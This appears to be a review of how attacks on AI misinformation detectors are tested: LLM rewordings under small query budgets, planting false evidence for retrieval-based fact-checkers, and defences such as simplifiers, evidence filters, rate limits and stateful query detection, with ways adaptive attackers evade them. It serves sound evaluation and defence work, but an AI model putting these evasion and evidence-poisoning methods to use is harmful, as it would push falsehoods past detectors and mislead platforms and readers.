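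Bethany and colleagues offer two other reasons to trust the texts. The first is that successful rewordings averaged 0.84 to 0.86 on one similarity measure, well above its threshold of 0.77. But the average had to exceed the threshold, because the attack only counted texts that scored above it. The second is that the changes were stylistic, but the successful rewordings expressed uncertainty more often than the originals did, and a claim that something may have happened can be true when the plain claim is false. GPT-4o both wrote the rewordings and judged whether they kept the meaning, which Bethany and colleagues acknowledge as a possible source of bias.

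### DECEIVE-AFC with and without its meaning check

Ou and colleagues used a more precise logical test while practising their attack on the substitute. A separate language model had to find that the original and reworded claims implied each other. The qualified hospital claim should fail this test. If the whole hospital closed, part of it closed, but the reverse doesn't follow.

In the final scoring, Ou and colleagues accepted lower similarity scores and required only that the two claims did not contradict each other. The qualified hospital claim could pass this weaker logical test, since a full closure doesn't contradict a partial one. They loosened the limits because misleading a detector often takes a subtle shift in meaning. Such shifts are also the most likely to make the new verdict correct, so the result depends heavily on whoever reviewed the borderline cases. The paper doesn't report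 how many cases they reviewed, how many they rejected or how often they agreed.

The researchers also ran the attack without the meaning check during practice, while keeping the final validity check.

| Version of the attack | Verdicts changed | Valid successes | Share of changed verdicts that were invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the meaning check during practice | 42.1% | 36.6% | 13% |
| Without it | 43.3% | 23.1% | 47% |

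The last column is a calculation that assumes the two rates have the same denominator. The version without the check changed slightly more verdicts but produced far fewer valid successes. Nearly half of its changed verdicts came from texts that failed the final check.

A tester who checks validity only at the end can underestimate the detector's vulnerability, because the attack program may stop at a rewording that changes the claim and leave its remaining attempts unused. If the check also runs during the attack, the program can reject that rewording and try again, and it may find a valid one. The test should use the check both during the attack and in the final count.

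### Human comparisons and their limits

In the TREPAT article, two linguists compared TREPAT's altered texts with those of the strongest rival attack for each task and classifier. They saw the original with both altered versions, in random order, and chose which version better preserved the meaning and which sounded more natural. They could also answer "both" or "neither". The table shows how often they preferred TREPAT when they chose just one version.

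| Task | Cases in the sample | TREPAT preferred for meaning | TREPAT preferred for naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 165 | 64% | 53% |
| Claims with evidence | 100 | 66% | 40% |
| Rumour threads | 41 | 69% | 52% |
| News articles | 44 | 75% | 59% |

TREPAT preserved meaning better than its rival in all four tasks, but its fact-checking texts sounded less natural. The article attributes some of the failures to LLMs that repeated information or inserted phrases in odd places. Both linguists judged a quarter of the cases, and when both made a clear choice, they agreed 75% of the time on meaning and 63% on naturalness. Choosing at random between two versions would produce agreement about half the time, so the differences in naturalness are weak evidence.

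The comparison also doesn't show what share of TREPAT's texts were valid. A text that distorts the claim can still be better than a rival that distorts it more, and the article doesn't report how often the linguists answered "neither". The sample included only originals on which both attacks had succeeded. On news against BERT, TREPAT-simple changed 30% of verdicts and the best rival changed 11%, so for at least 60% of TREPAT-simple's successes there was no successful rival text to compare them with.

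InCrediblAE's judges instead decided whether each altered text preserved the meaning, changed it or made no sense. One participant and one organiser judged each pair, and another organiser settled disagreements. A tester can apply the resulting share of valid texts to a success rate. For BeamAttack, that share was 7%, so even if the attack had changed every verdict, only seven in 100 successes would have been valid. The instructions were also stricter than those for the ten-query attack, since a changed name, date or place counted as a change of meaning.

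According to the TREPAT article, the competition showed that automatic measures match human judgement poorly. BeamAttack ranked near the top on automatic scores despite that 7%, while human judges rated the last-placed team's texts highly for preserving content. That team had replaced characters with others that look similar. A reader may barely notice such a change, but it can sharply lower BODEGA's scores, which Przybyła and colleagues calculate from the stored text.

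The TREPAT paper's meaning scores for news articles are also hard to interpret. In its successful attacks on BERT, the modified BERT-ATTACK changed less than 1% of an article's characters on average and scored 0.67. TREPAT-simple changed over 2% but scored 0.90. Although the two attacks succeeded on different articles, a tester couldn't choose a sensible minimum score from these figures alone.

Human ratings contain errors too. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* asked people to rate the similarity of identical texts, which should have received 5 out of 5. News texts averaged 4.96, but film reviews averaged 4.13. A tester can estimate this kind of error by mixing in identical pairs and pairs with a known change of meaning, without telling the judges which they are.

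### How invalid texts lower a success rate

A validity check that makes few mistakes can still let through many false successes, because rewordings that change the claim are more likely to change the detector's verdict. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 rewordings, of which 700 preserve the claim and 300 don't. The check accepts 80% of the valid rewordings and 10% of the invalid ones. The detector changes its verdict on 5% of the valid rewordings and half of the invalid ones, often because the reworded claim is true.

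| | Valid texts | Invalid texts |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 700 | 300 |
| Accepted by the check | 560 | 30 |
| Accepted, with a changed verdict | 28 | 15 |

Only 5% of the accepted texts are invalid, but they make up 15 of the 43 counted successes (35%). A check that performs well on a general sample of rewordings may therefore perform much worse on the successful ones, so human judges need to see the successes themselves.

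If a share e of the counted successes is invalid, the rate of valid successes is the reported rate multiplied by (1 − e). The next table applies this to the full ten-query attack, using hypothetical values of e because nobody has measured the real one.

| System | Reported success rate | If 10% are invalid | If 20% are invalid | If 35% are invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 19.95% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 13.0% |
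| ICL | 30.35% | 27.3% | 24.3% | 19.7% |
| Verifact | 40.34% | 36.3% | 32.3% | 26.2% |

These adjusted rates are lower bounds on what ten attempts could achieve. The attack stopped at its first counted success, so if that text was invalid, a later attempt might have produced a valid one. The checks also rejected many rewordings that the students had accepted, and some of those may have changed the verdict.

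One person could measure the true share of invalid successes by judging all 360 or so successes against the three modern systems. This would take less than four hours at the pace InCrediblAE's organisers asked of participants, about 100 pairs an hour. A random sample would be quicker but leave more uncertainty. If judges examined 50 of Verifact's successes and found ten invalid, the true share could be anywhere from about 11% to 33%, and the adjusted success rate from 27% to 36%.

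### Why small budgets make the problem worse

An attacker with thousands of queries can try one small edit at a time and stop as soon as the verdict changes, but one with only ten has to change more in each attempt, which favours rewriting the whole sentence. TREPAT shows this trade-off, since its simple version submits complete rewrites and its full version combines small edits. The table compares how the two versions perform against BERT classifiers with at most 50 queries. The meaning scores cover only texts that changed the verdict.

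| Task | Meaning score, simple | Meaning score, full | Average queries, simple | Average queries, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 0.54 | 0.71 | 25.9 | 27.9 |
| Claims with evidence | 0.73 | 0.82 | 25.3 | 33.6 |
| Rumour threads | 0.69 | 0.87 | 44.5 | 45.4 |
| News articles | 0.90 | 0.94 | 38.2 | 44.2 |

The simple version changed more verdicts with fewer queries in every task, but its texts had lower meaning scores. Someone who compared only success rates under a small query budget would choose the version that probably produces more invalid texts.

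Some attacks, such as BeamAttack, make only small edits even with a small query budget. BeamAttack succeeded on only 10% of the fact-checking texts within its 50 queries, but its successful texts had an average meaning score of 0.90. When a reported success rate is high after very few attempts, a tester should check how much of the text the attack changed. In the ten-query experiment, successful rewordings differed from the originals by an average of 70 to 86 single-character edits, on claims that averaged only 103 characters.

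### Whether the altered text still works on readers

A valid rewording can fool a detector and still be useless to the person who posts it. *CAMOUFLAGE* says that altered claims must deceive a human audience as well as the detector, but it uses equivalence and coherence as proxies for this. Its successful texts were 28% to 54% longer than the originals, and their reading level rose from about eighth grade to college. Some readers may scroll past a longer, harder post, while others may find it more authoritative. None of the four experiments measured whether readers understood, believed or shared the altered claims.

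Side-by-side comparisons can't settle this, because a real reader sees only one version. Judges who see both hospital claims will notice the words "part of". A reader of the qualified claim alone may overlook them and conclude that the hospital has closed. The claim would then be true but misleading. A detector that labels it true has not made a factual error, but the platform may still want to add context.

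To measure the effect, a tester could randomly show each reader either the original or the altered claim, then ask what happened to the hospital, how likely the claim is to be true and whether they would share it. An invented town such as Marlow Bay works well because nobody has prior beliefs about it, and the tester can explain the deception afterwards. Suppose 30% of those who read the original believe that the hospital closed, compared with 18% of those who read the altered version. The altered claim then has 60% of the original's effect. If an operator got 200 such claims past a detector, the claims would persuade about as many people as 120 unaltered ones, assuming each claim had the same number of readers.

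## Test defences against an attacker under the same limits

The baseline for judging a defence is the attack's success rate against the undefended detector, counting only valid texts. The tester then adds the defence and lets the attacker look for a way round it under the same limits. The report should give the new attack's success rate, the accuracy the detector loses on ordinary texts, and the resources needed to run the defence.

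A common shortcut is to skip the new attack and run the old altered texts through the defended detector. Let f be the undefended detector, g the defended one, and S(A, f) the success rate of attack A on f within the budget. If A₀ is the best attack on f, the shortcut measures the protection as

S(A₀, f) − S(A₀, g).

An attacker who knows about the defence will instead choose whichever attack works best on g, so the real protection is

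S(A₀, f) − max S(A, g),

where the maximum covers every attack that fits the budget. A₀ is one of those attacks, so the real protection can't be larger than the shortcut's figure and is usually smaller.

The main source for this rule is *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), which tested 13 defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and got round all of them. Nearly all the original evaluations had included adaptive attacks, but the evaluators had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adapting an attack to a defence, so a report should explain how the tester designed the attack and what else they tried. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem with LLMs, where adaptive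 attacks bypassed 12 defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions, most of them more than 90% of the time.

Both teams gave the attacker far more than ten verdicts. Tramèr and colleagues assumed white-box access, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. Their results therefore don't show that a given defence would fail within ten queries.

### A worked example

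Suppose a tester has 500 false claims and 500 true ones, and allows ten queries per claim. The numbers below are invented.

| Measurement | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| False claims missed without an attack | 50 of 500 | 60 of 500 |
| Caught claims that pass, using the old altered texts | 150 of 450 (33%) | 60 of 450 (13%) |
| Caught claims that pass, after the attacker adapts | Not applicable | 110 of 440 (25%) |
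| All false claims that pass | 200 of 500 (40%) | 170 of 500 (34%) |
| True claims labelled false | 30 of 500 (6%) | 35 of 500 (7%) |
| Running cost per text | $0.002 | $0.004 |

When tested on the old texts, the defence appears to cut the attack's success rate by more than half. Once the attacker adapts, the defence reduces the share of all false claims that pass by only six percentage points, partly because the defended detector misses ten more claims even without an attack.

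The one-point loss on true claims affects many posts because most posts on a platform are not misinformation. If 1% of 100,000 posts are false and all of those come from attackers, the defence stops 60 more false posts and mislabels 990 more true ones. A sample of 500 true claims has a margin of error of about three points, so the tester would need several thousand to measure a one-point change.

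### Simplifying texts before detection

Bethany and colleagues noticed that their successful rewordings were longer and harder to read than the originals. As a defence, they used GPT-4o to simplify each text before passing it to the detector.

| System | Success rate without the defence | Success rate with it | Share of successes that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 30.35% | 10.57% | 35% |
| Verifact | 40.34% | 20.77% | 51% |
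| Perplexity | 19.95% | 10.43% | 52% |
| ClaimBuster | 97.02% | 58.28% | 60% |

Bethany and colleagues describe simplifying the finished rewordings, but they don't describe a new attack on the defended systems. In effect, the attacker had up to ten attempts on each undefended system and one on the defended version. The two models that fitted Verifact's success curve earlier give a rough estimate of the effect. If the simplifier blocked 48.5% of the rewordings that would otherwise pass, regardless of the claim, an attacker who kept trying after each blocked text, up to ten attempts, would succeed on about 28% to 33% of claims instead of 20.77%.

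That attacker hasn't even adapted to the defence. The simplifier is a commercial LLM with short instructions, so an attacker could build a similar one and test every draft on it before using a query. A fair test would allow this practice and report it separately.

Some of the drop may also be unrelated to simplification. The team selected these rewordings because each had changed a verdict once, and a detector whose answers vary might return to its original verdict on some of them when tested again. Resubmitting the unsimplified rewordings would show how many, but the article doesn't report this control.

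The article also doesn't report accuracy on unaltered claims, which matters because the team told the simplifier to remove ambiguous qualifiers as well as to preserve the exact meaning. If a user truthfully posts that Marlow Bay closed part of its only hospital and the simplifier drops "part of", the detector will reject a claim that the user never made. Removing qualifiers could also make the defence look better than it is. If a successful rewording had become true because of an added qualifier, removing the qualifier would restore the false claim, and the detector would catch it. The defence would then appear to stop an attack that a validity check should already have excluded from the attack's successes.

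### Filtering planted evidence

He et al. tried two defences with about eight planted documents per claim, a share of 1%. In the first, the detector checked a paraphrase of the claim that the attacker had targeted. In the second, it sorted the documents from each search into two groups by similarity and removed the more tightly clustered group, because an attacker's documents tend to resemble one another. The table shows the share of verdicts that each attack completely reversed.

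| Attack and detector | No defence | Paraphrased claim | Clustered documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact2Fiction on DEFAME | 42.4% | 39.4% | 26.0% |
| Fact2Fiction on InFact | 46.0% | 39.4% | 26.6% |
| PoisonedRAG on DEFAME | 33.5% | 34.2% | 10.0% |
| PoisonedRAG on InFact | 35.8% | 35.4% | 13.9% |

Across 269 claims, paraphrasing prevented only about eight of Fact2Fiction's reversals on DEFAME, which could easily be random variation. A small effect makes sense because Fact2Fiction aims its documents at the sub-questions behind a claim, and those stay much the same when the wording changes.

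The cluster filter removed about 40% of Fact2Fiction's reversals, so it worked better than He and colleagues suggest when they call current defences ineffective. But it removed 61% to 70% of PoisonedRAG's, so someone who tested it only against that older attack would have greatly overestimated it. Fact2Fiction probably resists the filter better because it writes documents for many different sub-questions, which makes them less alike. Its designers describe no version that adapts to the filter, so 26% may not be the worst case either.

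The filter also helps less against an attacker who only wants a false claim to avoid the "refuted" label. When every wrong verdict counts as a failure, including "not enough evidence", the filter reduced the failure rate only from 55.8% to 47.2% on DEFAME and from 65.3% to 47.5% on InFact. These rates again combine true and false claims. Planted documents still made up 46% of the evidence DEFAME retrieved.

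He and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the filter when no documents have been planted. Genuine documents can cluster too, for example when several newspapers print the same agency report, and the filter might then discard the best evidence. He and colleagues also considered filtering out text that a language model finds unusually hard to predict, but Fact2Fiction's documents were too similar to genuine ones on this measure for such a filter to separate them.

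### Contaminated training evidence

Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, measured the loss in performance on clean data. They used an LLM to write five misleading sentences for each training claim in two datasets, RAWFC and LIAR-RAW, and added them to the evidence. The planted sentences made up 3.1% of RAWFC's evidence and 7.4% of LIAR-RAW's. They then trained DeBERTa, a small classifier, to judge claims from whatever evidence the system retrieved.

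Their defence, GLAD, retrieves 20 sentences and scores each one by how poorly it fits the others in meaning and vocabulary. It then passes the ten least suspicious to the classifier. The table gives F1 scores averaged over five runs, with two retrievers, Nomic and Qwen.

| Dataset and retriever | Clean | Contaminated | Contaminated, with GLAD | Clean, with GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC, Nomic | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.570 | 0.561 |
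| RAWFC, Qwen | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.563 | 0.562 |
| LIAR-RAW, Nomic | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.236 | 0.270 |
| LIAR-RAW, Qwen | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.239 | 0.269 |

On LIAR-RAW, contamination halved the score and GLAD recovered 73% to 80% of the loss. On RAWFC, contamination lowered the score by only about as much as it varies between runs, so the recovery there means little. With clean evidence, GLAD changed the score by at most 0.012, also within the variation between runs.

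Qazi and colleagues report that GLAD removed 70% to 86% of the planted sentences. The right baseline is about 50%, because GLAD always discards half of what it retrieves, and removing ten sentences at random would remove about half of the planted ones.

The experiment covers a different attack from Fact2Fiction. The planted sentences appeared only in the training evidence, and the evidence for the test claims was clean. The results therefore show how well GLAD protects a classifier during training, not what happens when a working detector finds a false page about Marlow Bay. The attacker also didn't know about the defence. Qazi and colleagues call this the easier setting and name adaptive attacks as the most pressing next test.

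GLAD and the cluster filter rely on nearly opposite assumptions. GLAD treats sentences that don't fit with the rest as suspicious, while the cluster filter treats documents as suspicious when they are too similar. GLAD's assumption is reasonable when most of the evidence is genuine. But Fact2Fiction's planted documents made up 65% of what DEFAME retrieved, and in a data void an attacker's pages may be the only ones on the subject. GLAD could then keep the planted documents and discard the genuine ones. A tester should vary how much of the retrieved evidence is planted, because a filter that works when the share is 20% may do harm when it is 65%.

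### Matching posts to known falsehoods

In *Toward a Safer Web*, Aldahoul and Zaki (2025) built a detector from several LLM agents. One agent collects text from a web page, others route it and check that nothing was skipped, and one makes the decision. That agent searches a database of 5,000 false headlines from Snopes and PolitiFact for the closest match to the text, then uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to judge whether the two are about the same thing.

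The team tested the detector on 5,000 false headlines and 2,000 true ones. They used GPT-4o-mini to turn the headlines into multiple-choice questions, longer passages in five languages other than English, and long English articles. With the embedding model used for the main results, the detector caught 95.2% to 99.3% of the altered false headlines and passed 87.3% to 95.2% of the altered true ones. On unaltered headlines, it caught 99.8% of the false ones but passed only about 85% of the true ones.

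However, the database contained the headline behind every false text in the test. The experiment shows that the system can recognise a known falsehood in a new format or language, which is useful because people repeat old claims, but it doesn't test new falsehoods. If someone invented the closure of Marlow Bay's hospital today, the database would have no match, and the system would presumably let the claim through even without an attack.

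The attacks were also fixed, with one format for each text and no further attempts after a failure. Aldahoul and Zaki tried two sets of instructions for the detector on each kind of attack and reported the better one, but an operator doesn't know in advance which attack is coming. The comparison with Llama alone, which caught almost none of the altered falsehoods, is also uneven. In those tests, the team asked Llama to translate, summarise or answer a question, and counted it as detecting misinformation only if it refused.

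An optional agent made the search two to eight times faster by limiting it to headlines on the same topic, but it included the right topic for only 78% of the multiple-choice questions. When it leaves out the right topic, the system cannot find the matching headline. Using the agent would therefore lower the system's high detection rate, and the main results don't include this loss.

### Limiting attempts and feedback

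An operator can also make a detector harder to attack without changing it, for example by limiting queries. If a platform cuts the limit from ten queries to four and the tester simply gives the attacker four, the tester has assumed that the limit works. To keep the attacker's budget the same, the tester should instead fix the attacker's money and time, then measure how many queries the attacker can make.

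| Defence | Attackers it hinders | Attackers it barely affects | What honest users may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Someone running a long search from one account | An operator with many accounts | Newsrooms and researchers can check fewer claims |
| Account checks | Buyers of cheap accounts in bulk | Holders of a few trusted accounts | Privacy, and access for people who can't pass the check |
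| Detection of similar queries | Programs that send many near-copies | Someone who sends a few varied rewordings | People comparing versions of a rumour may get blocked |
| Hidden scores | Programs that follow small changes in the score | An LLM rewriter that needs only verdicts | They can't tell a near-certain verdict from a doubtful one |
| Delayed or withheld reasons | Someone planning evidence around the detector's reasoning | Someone who rewords claims without using the reasons | They find it harder to correct or contest an error |

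None of these defences stops an attacker from practising on a substitute detector, because doing so sends no queries to the target. Rate limits also do little against attacks that plant evidence, since Fact2Fiction needs only one query per claim.

Even with a strictly enforced limit of four attempts per claim, the ten-query attack would keep 60% to 75% of its successes, enough to flip 24% to 30% of the claims that Verifact had judged correctly. A limit per account would do less, because the attacker can add accounts. Cutting the limit from ten posts a day to four would raise the number of accounts needed for 5,000 queries in a day from 500 to 1,250, and their cost from about $50 to $125 at X's average verification price.

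Stricter account checks would help by making accounts more expensive. If each account cost $5, replacing the 715 accounts in the earlier campaign would cost about $3,600 instead of $70. This might deter a small spammer, but probably not a state unit. Account checks and rate limits also work better together, since an attacker can escape a limit only by getting more accounts.

Hiding scores is easy and stops programs such as XARELLO from using the target directly. They can still use scores from a substitute model, although the results may transfer badly. An operator that wants to tell users how certain a verdict is could show a few broad levels of confidence. An attacker would still learn when a text changed level, so the tester should include those levels in the feedback.

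### Detecting repeated queries

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed detecting attacks from the history of queries rather than from each query alone. Many attacks on image classifiers send long runs of nearly identical images, so a service can compare each new query with earlier ones and ban an account that sends too many similar images. The paper also introduced an attack that disguises the similarity.

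If a defence compares queries only within each account, an attacker can avoid detection by spreading them over several accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) therefore keeps one record for all users and rejects any query that is too close to an earlier one. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) report in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that Blacklight stopped every attack in its own evaluation. But an attacker can learn from rejections about how similar two queries can be. Feng and colleagues used that information to space out later queries, and their attacks' success rate against several such defences rose from almost 0% to almost 100% on multiple datasets.

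Other papers identify similar weaknesses. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports another way to evade Blacklight, and *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that defences that compare queries one pair at a time raise false alarms and are weak against adaptive attacks. For malware detectors, *MalProtect* (2023) reports that an attack evaded earlier defences of this kind more than 60% of the time in most cases, but evaded its own defence at most about 18% of the time.

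These results concern images and malware, and a ten-query attack on text gives such a defence much less to detect. Blacklight's designers expected to clear its record once a day. They estimated, according to Feng and colleagues, that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to finish the fastest successful attack. But an attacker with ten rewordings could send one a day and finish in ten days.

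When a rumour spreads, thousands of honest users may ask a fact-checking service about it in slightly different words. If the service compares queries across all accounts, it may reject many of these people along with the attacker. Comparing queries only within each account reduces that risk, but lets an attacker avoid detection by spreading queries over several accounts. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* describes the same risk of rejecting honest users for images, where a series of stills from a security camera could look like an attack.

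A fact-checking service could also recognise when a new query makes a claim it has already checked, and return the earlier verdict. The attacker would get no new attempt, and honest users would still get an answer. Matching claims is difficult, though. If the service treats "closed part of its only hospital" as the same claim as "closed its only hospital", it will give a true post the verdict for a false one. A tester should therefore measure how often the service confuses similar claims with different truth values, as well as how many rewordings it recognises. The service would also need to recheck old verdicts, or it would repeat any early mistake to everyone who asked later.

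### Delaying replies and reasons

Delaying each verdict by a day mainly hinders attacks that use one reply to design the next text, such as word-substitution programs that repair a text step by step. An attacker who already has ten valid rewordings can post them all at once from different accounts, so the ten attempts don't have to take ten days.

Delaying the reasons also does little against planted evidence, because the attacker can wait for the reasons and the documents stay online. Withholding the reasons altogether mainly hinders an attacker who can plant only a few documents, and EU law often bars platforms from doing so. He et al. didn't measure what readers or posters lose when no reasons are given.

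An operator could measure this by showing some real users verdicts with reasons and others the verdicts alone. Some of the verdicts would be wrong because of planted evidence, and the operator could compare how often each group notices the mistakes. If readers catch many of these errors by looking at the sources, withholding the reasons could let more false verdicts stand than it prevents.
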